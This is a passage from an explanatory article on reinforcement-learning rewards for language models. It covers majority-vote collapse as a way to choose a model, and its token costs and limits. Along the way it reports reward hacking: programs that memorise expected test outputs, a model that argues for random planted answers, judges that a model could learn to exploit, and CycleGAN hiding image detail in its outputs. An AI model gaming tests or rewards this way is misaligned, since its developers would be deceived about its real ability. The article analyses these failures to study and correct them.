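For example, a program can pass a set of tests by storing the expected outputs and fail on every other input. A valid formal proof may prove the wrong thing if someone mistranslated the original problem. Even a comparison with the correct answer can reward the wrong behaviour. In another experiment, Rentschler and Roberts put the correct answer in the model's prompt during training. The model earned its reward by relying on that answer, and when they later supplied random answers, it argued for those.

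Rewarding the reasoning reduced this problem. When the judge was asked whether the solution led logically from the problem to its answer, the trained model was more than 80% accurate despite the random answers. But that reward also comes from a judge that a model could learn to exploit.

Other rewards in He and colleagues' external category use existing text. One method rewards a model for predicting the next word of a document that it can't influence. Another, DuPO, rewards a model for recovering the original input from its own output. CycleGAN had a similar objective and met it by hiding details of photographs in the maps it generated, so a model can still satisfy a reward that uses outside data in an unwanted way.

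External checks therefore don't eliminate reward hacking, but they make it easier to fix. A developer who notices that a program has stored the expected outputs can add new tests that the program will fail. Adding rollouts to a vote, by contrast, doesn't expose a mistake the rollouts share. The main limitation of external checks is that no program can check the answers to many questions, including most in history or medicine.

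### Using collapse to choose a model

He and colleagues also used the collapse to predict which models would benefit most from reinforcement learning with correct answers, without training them all that way. They trained each model with majority-vote rewards until reward accuracy fell below 1%, a point they called the model collapse step. A model that lasts longer has initial preferences that better match the correct answers, so it should also gain more from reinforcement learning with those answers.

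They tested this on seven models from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families, measuring success by each model's gain on AIME 2024 after one pass through DAPO with correct answers. The collapse step correlated strongly with this gain and predicted it at least as well as a common alternative, which compares a model's success rate in one attempt with its success rate in 256.

To save time, the researchers deliberately used settings that cause early collapse, such as a mini-batch size of 1. The order of the models stayed roughly the same under different settings. They estimate the cost, in tokens, as follows:

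- majority voting until collapse: 7,000 tokens × 8 rollouts × 32 problems × 662 steps = 1.19 billion
- training with correct answers: 7,000 tokens × 8 rollouts × 17,000 problems × 7 models = 6.66 billion.

The diagnostic therefore uses 5.6 times fewer tokens, but the saving depends on the number of problems per step. At the paper's default of 64, the diagnostic would use only 2.8 times fewer.

The correlation is also based on only seven models. Three collapsed within 22 steps, while the other four lasted between 112 and 195. The correlation may come mostly from the difference between these two groups. If so, the diagnostic could identify poor candidates without reliably ranking the good ones.

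He et al. describe the method as needing no correct answers, but their definition relies on reward accuracy, which can't be computed without an answer key. A developer could instead look for a sudden rise in agreement, but agreement also rises when a model is learning to solve the problems. A modest set of labelled problems would be enough to distinguish learning from failure, and the developer could also use it to decide when to stop training.
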